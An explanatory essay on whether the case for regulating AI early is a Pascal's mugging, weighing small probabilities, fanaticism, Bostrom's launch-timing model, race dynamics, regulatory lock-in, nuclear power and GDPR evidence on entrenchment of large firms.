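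One in a million is a cautious threshold for Pascal's mugging, and the 1% to 10% chances of early arrival that advocates cite are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. Early arrival might go well, so the chance of a bad outcome is smaller, but even the figure in the bottom row of the table, which starts from Chappell's deliberately low 1%, is 1,000 times the threshold.

Many people wrongly treat a 1% chance as if it were zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A legislator who considers a 1% chance of superintelligence too remote to discuss may be making the same mistake.

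The comparison with aviation does not answer the complaint that AI forecasts are guesswork, because engineers base their numbers on millions of flights. But a sceptic can allow for poor evidence without dismissing the risk. If an estimate of 0.5% seems outlandish, the sceptic can divide it by a hundred and still get 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times one in a million. To treat the risk as a Pascal's mugging, the sceptic must be confident that the estimate is thousands of times too high, and poor evidence hardly justifies that much confidence.

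The comparison also doesn't establish how much a government should spend. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a similar argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who used helmets and seatbelts as examples of reasonable action on small risks. The essay agrees that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that this makes arbitrarily large sacrifices reasonable at odds of one in a million. A seatbelt takes two seconds to put on. Aviation regulators demand spare engines and simulator training, but they do not ground every aircraft to eliminate the last one-in-a-million risk. The comparison therefore supports taking early AI seriously and buying cheap protection against it, but a trillion-dollar halt needs a separate argument.

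### The difference an action makes

Whether acting on a risk is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that the action prevents the disaster, so a high probability of disaster doesn't answer the charge. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads if you hand over your wallet. The stranger can't show that this isn't Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the chance of hell is 50%, because handing over your wallet is very unlikely to change how the coin lands.

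The reply fails because, although the danger is real and very likely, your wallet almost certainly has no effect on it. Similarly, if an asteroid had an even chance of hitting the Earth, a stranger's offer to deflect it by magic would almost certainly make no difference. Whether something is a mugging depends on the marginal probability, meaning how much the action changes the chance of the outcome. So an advocate who answers the charge by saying that the risk from AI is 10%, or 50%, has left out how much the proposed action would change that risk.

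A legislature can usually supply the missing part much more easily than a private citizen can. If it passes the rule in the earlier worked example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times one in a million. If 10,000 people campaign for the rule and together raise its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, each of them lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 400 million on average. A campaigner who is giving up a career for this might reasonably wonder whether it is a Pascal's mugging, but the legislature's effect on the risk is too large to justify the same worry.

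Even the campaigner's worry is weaker than it looks. If all 10,000 stay at home because their own contribution is negligible, together they give up a reduction of 1 in 40,000. Small risks add up in the same way on the road. By one rough estimate, crossing a road in Britain without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. You could dismiss that risk each time, but if you crossed this way once a day for 80 years, you would have about a 1 in 5 chance of being badly hurt. Small effects that add up to a large one are different from the mugger's promise, which adds up to nothing however many people pay.

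How much a legislature can change depends on its country and the law it passes. The US Congress has authority over the companies that train the strongest models, while a small country with no such company can do little alone about how those models are built. A weak rule may do almost nothing in any country. Requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine might be a good idea, but it would hardly stop a misaligned AI from seizing power. A sponsor who defended that rule as protection against extinction would be making an argument like Pascal's mugging, using enormous stakes to justify a measure that has almost no chance of affecting them.

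The larger the stakes, the smaller the reduction in risk an advocate has to show. The table below gives the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe at which a measure's benefits cover its cost, with each life again valued at $5 million.

| Assumed loss | For a $1 billion rule | For a $1 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| All 8 billion people now alive | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40,000 |
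| 10^17 lives (10 billion per century for a billion years) | 1 in 500 trillion | 1 in 500 billion |

In the first row, supporters have to show that a rule would have a noticeable effect. In the last, almost any rule passes. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging that exploits this low standard. The mugger has no magic powers and only wants a pint of beer. He relies on realistic facts about humanity's long-term future and on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it. By the same reasoning, a legislature could justify almost any bill as a defence against extinction.

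An AI rule can make a catastrophe more likely, whereas the stranger with the coin will either save everyone or do nothing. People who work on AI safety disagree about which measures increase the risk. If a rule has a clear mechanism, such as making a company secure its models against theft, people can debate whether the protection outweighs any new danger. But it is hard to answer Cohen's remark that opposite guesses are equally plausible when the claimed benefit is 1 in 500 trillion.

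Supporters of a weak rule may say that it is one of many small measures that together would make a real difference. That can be a good argument, for the same reason that looking before you cross the road is worthwhile. But they must then weigh the drawbacks of the whole programme against its benefits, and show that the other measures are likely to follow.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A government might hope to avoid this by treating any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), because people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes, in all likelihood, end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". Utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is.

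Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. It holds that any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. Wilkinson, who defends it, compares giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria with funding speculative research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, which is far less likely than picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition.

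According to Wilkinson, part of Monton's case is that we only live once. Maximising expected value is a good policy if you repeat a gamble often enough for the results to average out, but a human life is too short for that to happen with long shots. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different because countless people make them, so even long shots will succeed for somebody. This reply works for a one-in-a-million chance but is less convincing at 1 in 500 trillion, since governments will never pass anywhere near that many laws.

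The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another argument for a threshold. He argues that people cannot calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any sensible decision rule must allow a small margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with zero probability, so with a margin of error we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below some small probability, we may also ignore anything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the decision, but that kind of threshold does not rule out fanaticism.

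Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a more practical reason for treating a very small probability as zero, which is that the evidence is sometimes too coarse to estimate it precisely. This seems the best argument for a government to use, because an official who can't distinguish 1 in 500 trillion from zero has little reason to base a law on the difference.

However, whether an outcome falls below a fixed threshold depends on how finely one describes it, a flaw that Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe from AI is well above one in a million. But if the official divides it into thousands of detailed scenarios, each with its own date, company and type of failure, each may fall below the threshold, and the official could then ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better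 version of the threshold, which sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes up to some total probability, however many scenarios they contain.

This improved version would not protect a legislature from the most important form of the mugging. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the risk from AI is 0.5%, the legislature would still count the risk. It would also give full weight to the benefit of a rule that cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.4999975%, a difference of 1 in 40 million. To exclude such rules, it would have to ignore small differences in probability, even when the probabilities themselves are large. It might then reject 5,000 measures that each lowered the risk by one in a million, although together they would have removed it entirely.

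### The devil's tickets

Perhaps some more careful theory could ignore the mugger without going wrong elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has a high price. Their argument begins on your deathbed:

1. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life, with certainty.
2. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Ten times as much life for a 0.1% risk looks like a good trade, so you accept.
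3. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. This is a good trade for the same reason.
4. He keeps going. After n trades your ticket is good for 10^n years, with probability 0.999^n. Each trade multiplies your expected years of life by 9.99.
5. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years of happy life. The chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

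Every trade seemed to improve your position, but the last ticket is obviously worse than the first. You could refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. You could accept the final ticket, which they call recklessness. Or you could deny that a series of improvements leads to something better, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

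Timidity sounds like common sense, but it has implausible implications when other people's lives are at stake. Its most natural form limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so that beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. Francis gives an example in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper. Option A saves 1,000 people with probability 10.01%, while option B saves a trillion people with probability 10%. A timid theory must rank A above B in some case like this, though perhaps with a larger number of people. Suppose that in the 10% of cases where both options succeed, 1,000 of the people saved live in a distant galaxy, and somebody there will rescue them whatever you do. Your choice is then between a 0.01% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10% chance of saving nearly a trillion. B is clearly better, but the timid theory still ranks A higher, and would reverse that ranking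 if nobody in the distant galaxy were going to rescue those 1,000 people.

Recklessness avoids that oddity but has others. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite payoff. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and you receive 2^n years of life, where n is the number of heads. A reckless theory also ranks playing this game above every prize you could win from it.

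Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse, and he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities because people handle even a 1% chance badly. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that the convictions against fanaticism grow stronger with reflection. Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

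Tarsney also argues that in practice almost any reasonable theory must often rank options by their expected value. The argument needs only the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. We are already very uncertain about how well the world is going in ways our decisions don't affect. Adding this uncertainty to both a safe bet and a long shot makes their overall prospects more alike, and the one with the higher expected value is then often better by this principle. This stops happening when the probabilities are small enough, and people can then decline the long shot without being irrational.

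A legislature can act on AI without settling this dispute. The philosophers disagree about what to do at 1 in 10^21, but a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000 is an ordinary gamble by any of their standards, so the case against fanaticism does not justify ignoring it. The dispute is relevant only when someone multiplies a negligible effect on that chance by the value of humanity's whole future.

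### Which versions are open to the charge?

Chappell asks only for investigation and precautions, and this version of the argument is not a Pascal's mugging. Even if the risk of catastrophe is just 0.1%, a research programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower it by 1 in 100,000, or ten times one in a million. The programme might still be a poor use of money, as Jones's model implies under some assumptions, but that is an ordinary objection about cost and doesn't make the argument a Pascal's mugging.

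Karnofsky's case for making companies stop when their safeguards fall short is even less open to the charge of Pascal's mugging, because it assumes a higher probability of early arrival and the policy would act directly on the companies that might cause the harm. The charge also doesn't apply to a global halt to AI development if governments could enforce it, because the halt might remove most of the danger. Critics should instead object to its enormous cost or to the assumption that it would hold. But a campaigner comes close to Pascal's mugging by admitting that a treaty would almost certainly fail and arguing that it is still worth a trillion dollars because extinction would be so bad.

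The charge of Pascal's mugging is fair when an argument combines astronomical stakes with a negligible effect. It applies to arguments for weak rules presented as protection against extinction, and for any measure whose benefits exceed its costs only if we count 10^17 future lives. Advocates can avoid the charge by explaining what a rule would make AI developers do differently and why that would make a catastrophe noticeably less likely, and by checking that the benefits still exceed the costs when they count only people alive today.

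Opponents of regulation can commit the same fallacy. An investor who opposes mandatory safety testing because a month's delay might deprive humanity of a utopia is also multiplying a speculative effect by an astronomical value. Both sides should have to show how likely the testing rule is to cause the loss or prevent the catastrophe they predict.

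## Could regulating AI create catastrophic risks of its own?

Critics say the early-arrival argument can also count against the rules its supporters want. If a small chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is a reason to pass a rule, a small chance that the rule will cause one is also a reason to reject it.

Suppose a licensing law makes American AI companies more careful, which lowers the chance that one of their systems kills everyone from 0.5% to 0.48%. The law also slows the companies down, which raises the chance that a less careful foreign developer overtakes them and kills everyone, from 0.3% to 0.33%. At $5 million per life, the reduction in risk is worth $8 trillion, but the increase costs $12 trillion. Overall, the law causes an expected loss of 800,000 lives, or $4 trillion.

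The sponsors can't justify the law by pointing to the size of the stakes, because counting future generations multiplies both figures equally and makes the net loss bigger. The law would be worth having if the foreign risk rose by 0.01 points instead of 0.03, so to judge a rule, people have to look at how it might backfire and how likely that is.

### Delaying the benefits of AI

If advanced AI would save lives, slowing it down could lead to more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because people are already dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure diseases and reverse ageing might save most of them.

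Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

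(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The model also doesn't account for who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that x can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. On the second reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would pass the test, because the remaining 4% would live for so long. Bostrom claims only that the launch would raise life expectancy, and he later builds more realistic models.

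These let people choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying of other causes. In the simplest version, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The annual risk of dying from other causes is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If t comes out negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

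| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

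Many of these delays are probably too short, because the model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. The real rate is about 0.8%, based on 170,000 deaths a day. With that rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the delay a little, but it remains far longer than eight months.

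Bostrom also finds that the best delay gets longer if people value distant years less, or care less about a tenth century of life than about the next decade. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence is much better than life now. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence could lengthen the best delay far more. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

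The version of Bostrom's model most useful to a regulator deals with when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very rapidly for weeks or months once researchers have a finished system to study, then fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on their results. This is a reason not to halt development today, but it supports giving someone the power to hold back a finished system that keeps failing its tests.

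All these models count only people who are already alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily risks of "a few percent", far below 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity.

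Even so, delay can outweigh the benefit of a weak rule. The rule in the earlier worked example lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000, which saves 2 million lives on average. If superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, a 12-day delay would cancel that benefit. That assumption is extreme because treatments take years to test and distribute, and the launch might fail. But a sponsor who counts every life a rule might save should also count any deaths caused by delay.

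### Losing the lead to less careful developers

Developers in other countries may continue their work if one country slows down. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that restricting innovation in liberal democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Cowen (2023) asks why the United States should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of an international agreement when governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

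Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, explains why a joint halt to AI development might not last. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained little by cheating and building a few more. Cheating on an AI halt would bring a much bigger advantage. Better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year, so if the leading developers stopped, a rogue developer could soon overtake them.

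The danger that regulation will help a careless rival finish first depends on how much of its lead a country gives up. Suppose an American system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's system has a 20% chance, and the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 12%. If a rule cuts the American system's risk to 8%, the overall risk falls as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below one in three. A rule that delays American companies by a week would probably keep it below that, but a year's delay might not, since Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months.

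China may also be more careful than critics of regulation assume. Aschenbrenner thinks the Chinese Communist Party has reason to fear that AI will weaken its grip on power. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally close to dangerous capabilities, both countries might agree to pause large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

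Wanting to win the race is compatible with supporting safety measures, because an American company that wins with a system it can't control won't have protected anyone. Aschenbrenner insists that the United States must beat China, but he also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. He wanted independent auditors to test powerful models, and he wanted companies to hold back any model that was capable of catastrophic damage and failed its safety checks. At the time, he preferred voluntary commitments to government rules, partly because he distrusted the officials who would write them.

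### Locking in a bad rule

A rule can also do harm if it stays in force after people discover it was a mistake. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised this worry in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. But he fears that early regulation would commit society to a bad arrangement and so "bring about the world that we do not want".

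Ball's main example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He worries that an AI company worth $50 trillion would have dangerous power over everyone else, and thinks open-source systems might prevent this by spreading the technology widely. A legislature worried about rogue AI might restrict open-source models and find out later that it had removed the best protection against a concentration of power. Ball admits that he may be wrong and that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, but he argues that nobody yet knows enough to make the decision permanent.

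The wrong legal tool can cause similar trouble. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball expects these thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate the companies. Winter and Bullock give an older example, a 1992 American law on home taping of music that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

An obsolete law on home taping is a nuisance, but a badly designed pause on AI could be dangerous. Among the possibilities Bostrom lists are:

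- The pause exempts national security, so AI work moves into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more interest in destructive uses.
- Enforcing the pause requires a system of surveillance and control that makes the world more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

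Bostrom considers these risks plausible but gives no probabilities. They depend on how a government designs the pause. An exemption for the military would make the first more likely, and a fixed end date would make the last less likely.

Doing nothing can also lead to a bad arrangement that is hard to reverse. If an AI company became worth $50 trillion, it could use its wealth to block laws that might have restrained it. Ball's argument is therefore a better reason to avoid rules that are hard to repeal than to avoid rules altogether, and he seems to agree. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025, impressed by new "reasoning" models, he supported its successor, SB 53.

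### Nuclear power as a precedent

Opponents of early regulation often point to nuclear power, where fear of a rare disaster may have led to a much larger number of ordinary deaths. Winter and Bullock write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power would have saved, and they blame regulatory barriers for making it uncompetitive. They do not explain how they reached this number, but a rough calculation gives a similar one:

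1. Commonly used European estimates put deaths from coal power at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution. The figure for nuclear power, including accidents, is well below 1.
2. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one reactor prevents about 200 deaths a year.
3. If a country had built 100 more reactors and run them for 20 years, it would have prevented about 400,000 deaths.

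The number of deaths depends heavily on what the reactors would have replaced. Gas causes about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, so if the reactors had replaced gas instead of coal, the total would be under 50,000.

People also disagree about how much of the shortfall regulation caused. Critics of American regulators say that safety requirements kept changing while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for years longer. Others point to slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis, rising interest rates, and poor management by many builders. These causes are hard to separate, because a long regulatory delay does the most damage when interest rates are high. The number of deaths attributed to regulation should be halved if it caused only half the shortfall.

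Germany is a clearer case, because the government closed reactors that were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors. Within months it decided to close all of its reactors, and the last three shut down in 2023. Bostrom worries that a short pause on AI could turn into a permanent ban in the same way.

Nuclear power therefore shows that safety policy can kill many people without attracting much attention, but not that an AI rule with the same death toll would be a mistake. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people is equal, on average, to a loss of 400,000 lives. If an AI rule killed 400,000 people but lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000, it would save 2 million people on average, five times as many as it killed.

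Nuclear technology also includes weapons, and Winter and Bullock, who generally favour innovation, observe that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy unlimited numbers of them. They expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be just as important, and they think some government oversight is inevitable.

### Do the opposing risks cancel?

Both AI and its regulation could go wrong in many ways. Cowen comes close to saying that nobody can know anything and that we should carry on as before. He points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, and recommends "radical agnosticism" about existential risk from AI, on the grounds that every specific scenario is unlikely. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

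The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but that is hardly a reason to relax. Listing dozens of harmless possibilities, such as that the aliens want to buy uranium or convert us to their religion, does not make the ship any safer.

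People can justify very different estimates of the risk that AI will kill everyone by choosing the historical precedents that suit them. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution, and the earlier species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

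Alexander says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different number needs to argue for it. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. The 50% rule is shakier than the rest of his argument. If AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, the rule gives each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. It also gives 50% to the statement that regulating AI will lead to disaster, so someone who knew nothing would have no more reason to regulate than to refrain. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* drew a better lesson, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

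According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that responses such as Alexander's contained no historical analysis and did not address his own argument about China. The complaint about China is fair, since showing that AI is dangerous does not show that American restraint would make it less so. Cowen also says that standing still is not safe, because he expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever happens. But these are predictions too, and if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, it is hard to see how Cowen can be confident that waiting would make them worse.

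The catastrophic risks of regulating AI and of not regulating it cancel only if they are about the same size, and anyone who claims they cancel has to show that. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, mocking the fear of superintelligence, suggested that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth and that rapid progress in AI might be our only hope. Nobody can disprove this, but it is much less likely than a company losing control of its own AI, so it cancels almost none of that risk. It is far more plausible that a careless rival would overtake a regulated company, and that risk deserves a serious estimate. If the two risks still look equal after an honest attempt to compare them, they cancel, and the legislature should base its decision on the rule's ordinary costs and benefits.

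Some measures carry little opposing risk, so the comparison is easier. If a law makes AI companies report dangerous failures to the government, staff may spend a few days writing each report, but the company can keep training its models. A rival gains almost nothing, and the legislature can easily repeal the law if it proves useless. The reports could leak dangerous information. The paperwork could also distract people from more valuable safety work, which is one of Bostrom's worries about poor regulation. A government can reduce both dangers by keeping the reports secure and short.

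Other measures do not affect AI development. Ball worked on a federal framework requiring companies that make DNA and other genetic material to screen their customers and check that nobody is ordering a virus. He acknowledged to Wiblin that a determined terrorist could evade screening by splitting an order among several suppliers, and he would rely on intelligence agencies and disease surveillance to catch some of the attacks it misses. But screening makes an AI-assisted attack harder without delaying medical discoveries or helping foreign competitors.

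A national pause is much harder to defend, because it delays the benefits of AI, gives rivals time to catch up and may be difficult to end. Its supporters need to argue that it would reduce the danger from domestic AI by more than it would increase these other risks. In an international pause, the main rivals would stop too, but governments would need stronger enforcement, and a mistake would affect every country at once.

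## Do early AI rules entrench the largest companies?

A reporting law that gives foreign rivals no advantage can still help the largest companies at home. Some compliance work, such as paying a lawyer to read the law, is the same for every company, and a large company can spread the cost over more revenue. If compliance costs $1 million a year, it takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million, but 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns $100 billion. The small firm may have no profit left, while the large firm's profit would barely change. This effect, called entrenchment, can happen even if nobody lobbied for it.

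Entrenchment is a problem for the early-arrival argument because early rules reduce competition whether or not advanced AI arrives early. Ord puts the chance that advanced AI is more than five years away at about four in five. In that case, a rule adopted now would discourage new companies during those years without having prevented an early catastrophe.

Some rules create bigger barriers than paperwork does. Suppose a start-up has $100 million, spends $50 million a year and needs a licence for its first model. If the regulator takes a year to decide, the start-up spends half its money before it can sell anything, while an established rival keeps selling its existing models.

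Liability can also entrench large companies. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay a $500 million judgment, but a small one would need insurance, and insurers have no record of AI disasters to base a price on. But liability sometimes favours small firms, because a firm with few assets can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would hurt firms that build products on them. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it is on other people's computers, so a rule requiring either would amount to a ban on releasing such models. Start-ups that rely on free models would then have to buy access from the few companies that sell it.

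### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on whether early technology rules entrench large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies anywhere may do with the personal data of EU residents. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a company with revenue of €10 million could in theory be fined twice its annual revenue.

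Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, video hosting and counting visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, browsing through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

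Johnson and colleagues suggest that website owners may have preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. A bank might choose an AI supplier for the same reasons. If so, an AI law could help large companies even if it exempted their small competitors, because customers might have more trust in a supplier that was legally required to publish a safety plan.

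By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, vendor use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The overall recovery is not fully reassuring, because regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020 and websites may have learned that they could ignore the law.

The later figures are also harder to interpret than those for the first week. Vendor use had been growing for years, and the GDPR reached so many countries that Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without it. They did not observe prices, so nobody can tell from their data whether Google and Facebook used their stronger position to charge more.

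The GDPR also seems to have made it harder for start-ups to raise money. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. They found that the GDPR reduced the monthly number of EU deals by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The reduction was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. These figures suggest that fewer new firms got the chance to challenge established companies, though they do not show that established companies gained customers.

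In a comparison of this kind, an American boom can look like a European slump. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by also comparing industries that were more and less exposed to data regulation. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the more exposed European industries, relative to the comparison groups. If Europe had simply become less attractive to investors, the less exposed industries should have suffered too. The data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted.

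The most dramatic figures concern Google's app store, and they are also the least reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps between July 2016 and October 2019, and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the rate of new apps by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The missing new apps may have been a greater loss, since the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by about 40%.

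Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had been removing apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it later removed many that did not. The number of apps began falling in late March 2018, when 116,654 disappeared in a single day, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, had no comparable drop.

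This reply makes it hard to blame the GDPR for the loss of a third of all apps. But in a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the GDPR probably did put off some small developers. A developer who withdraws one app may keep several others, though, so the survey is consistent with a much smaller loss than a third.

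Together, the studies make it plausible that a technology law can favour large companies, at least for a while. They provide little evidence of how large the effect would be for frontier AI. The GDPR applies to one-person app developers as well as to Google, and it restricts something many of them need to earn money. A law that makes a few AI companies publish safety plans would not cover such small developers or restrict how companies earn money.

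The GDPR is a better guide to laws that regulate the uses of AI. Texas legislators considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, banking and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that even advertising a job on social media might have been covered, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

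### Whom the frontier AI laws cover

Defenders of early regulation reply that laws aimed at frontier developers exempt small firms. This is largely true in California and New York but less so in the EU. The laws measure a model's size by the number of operations, or basic calculations, used to train it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
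| Date | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Applied from August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Basic duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 operations |
| Heaviest duties | Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others the Commission designates |
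| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires little of smaller frontier developers. When they release a frontier model, they must publish basic facts such as its languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly update the state on the dangers of models they use internally.

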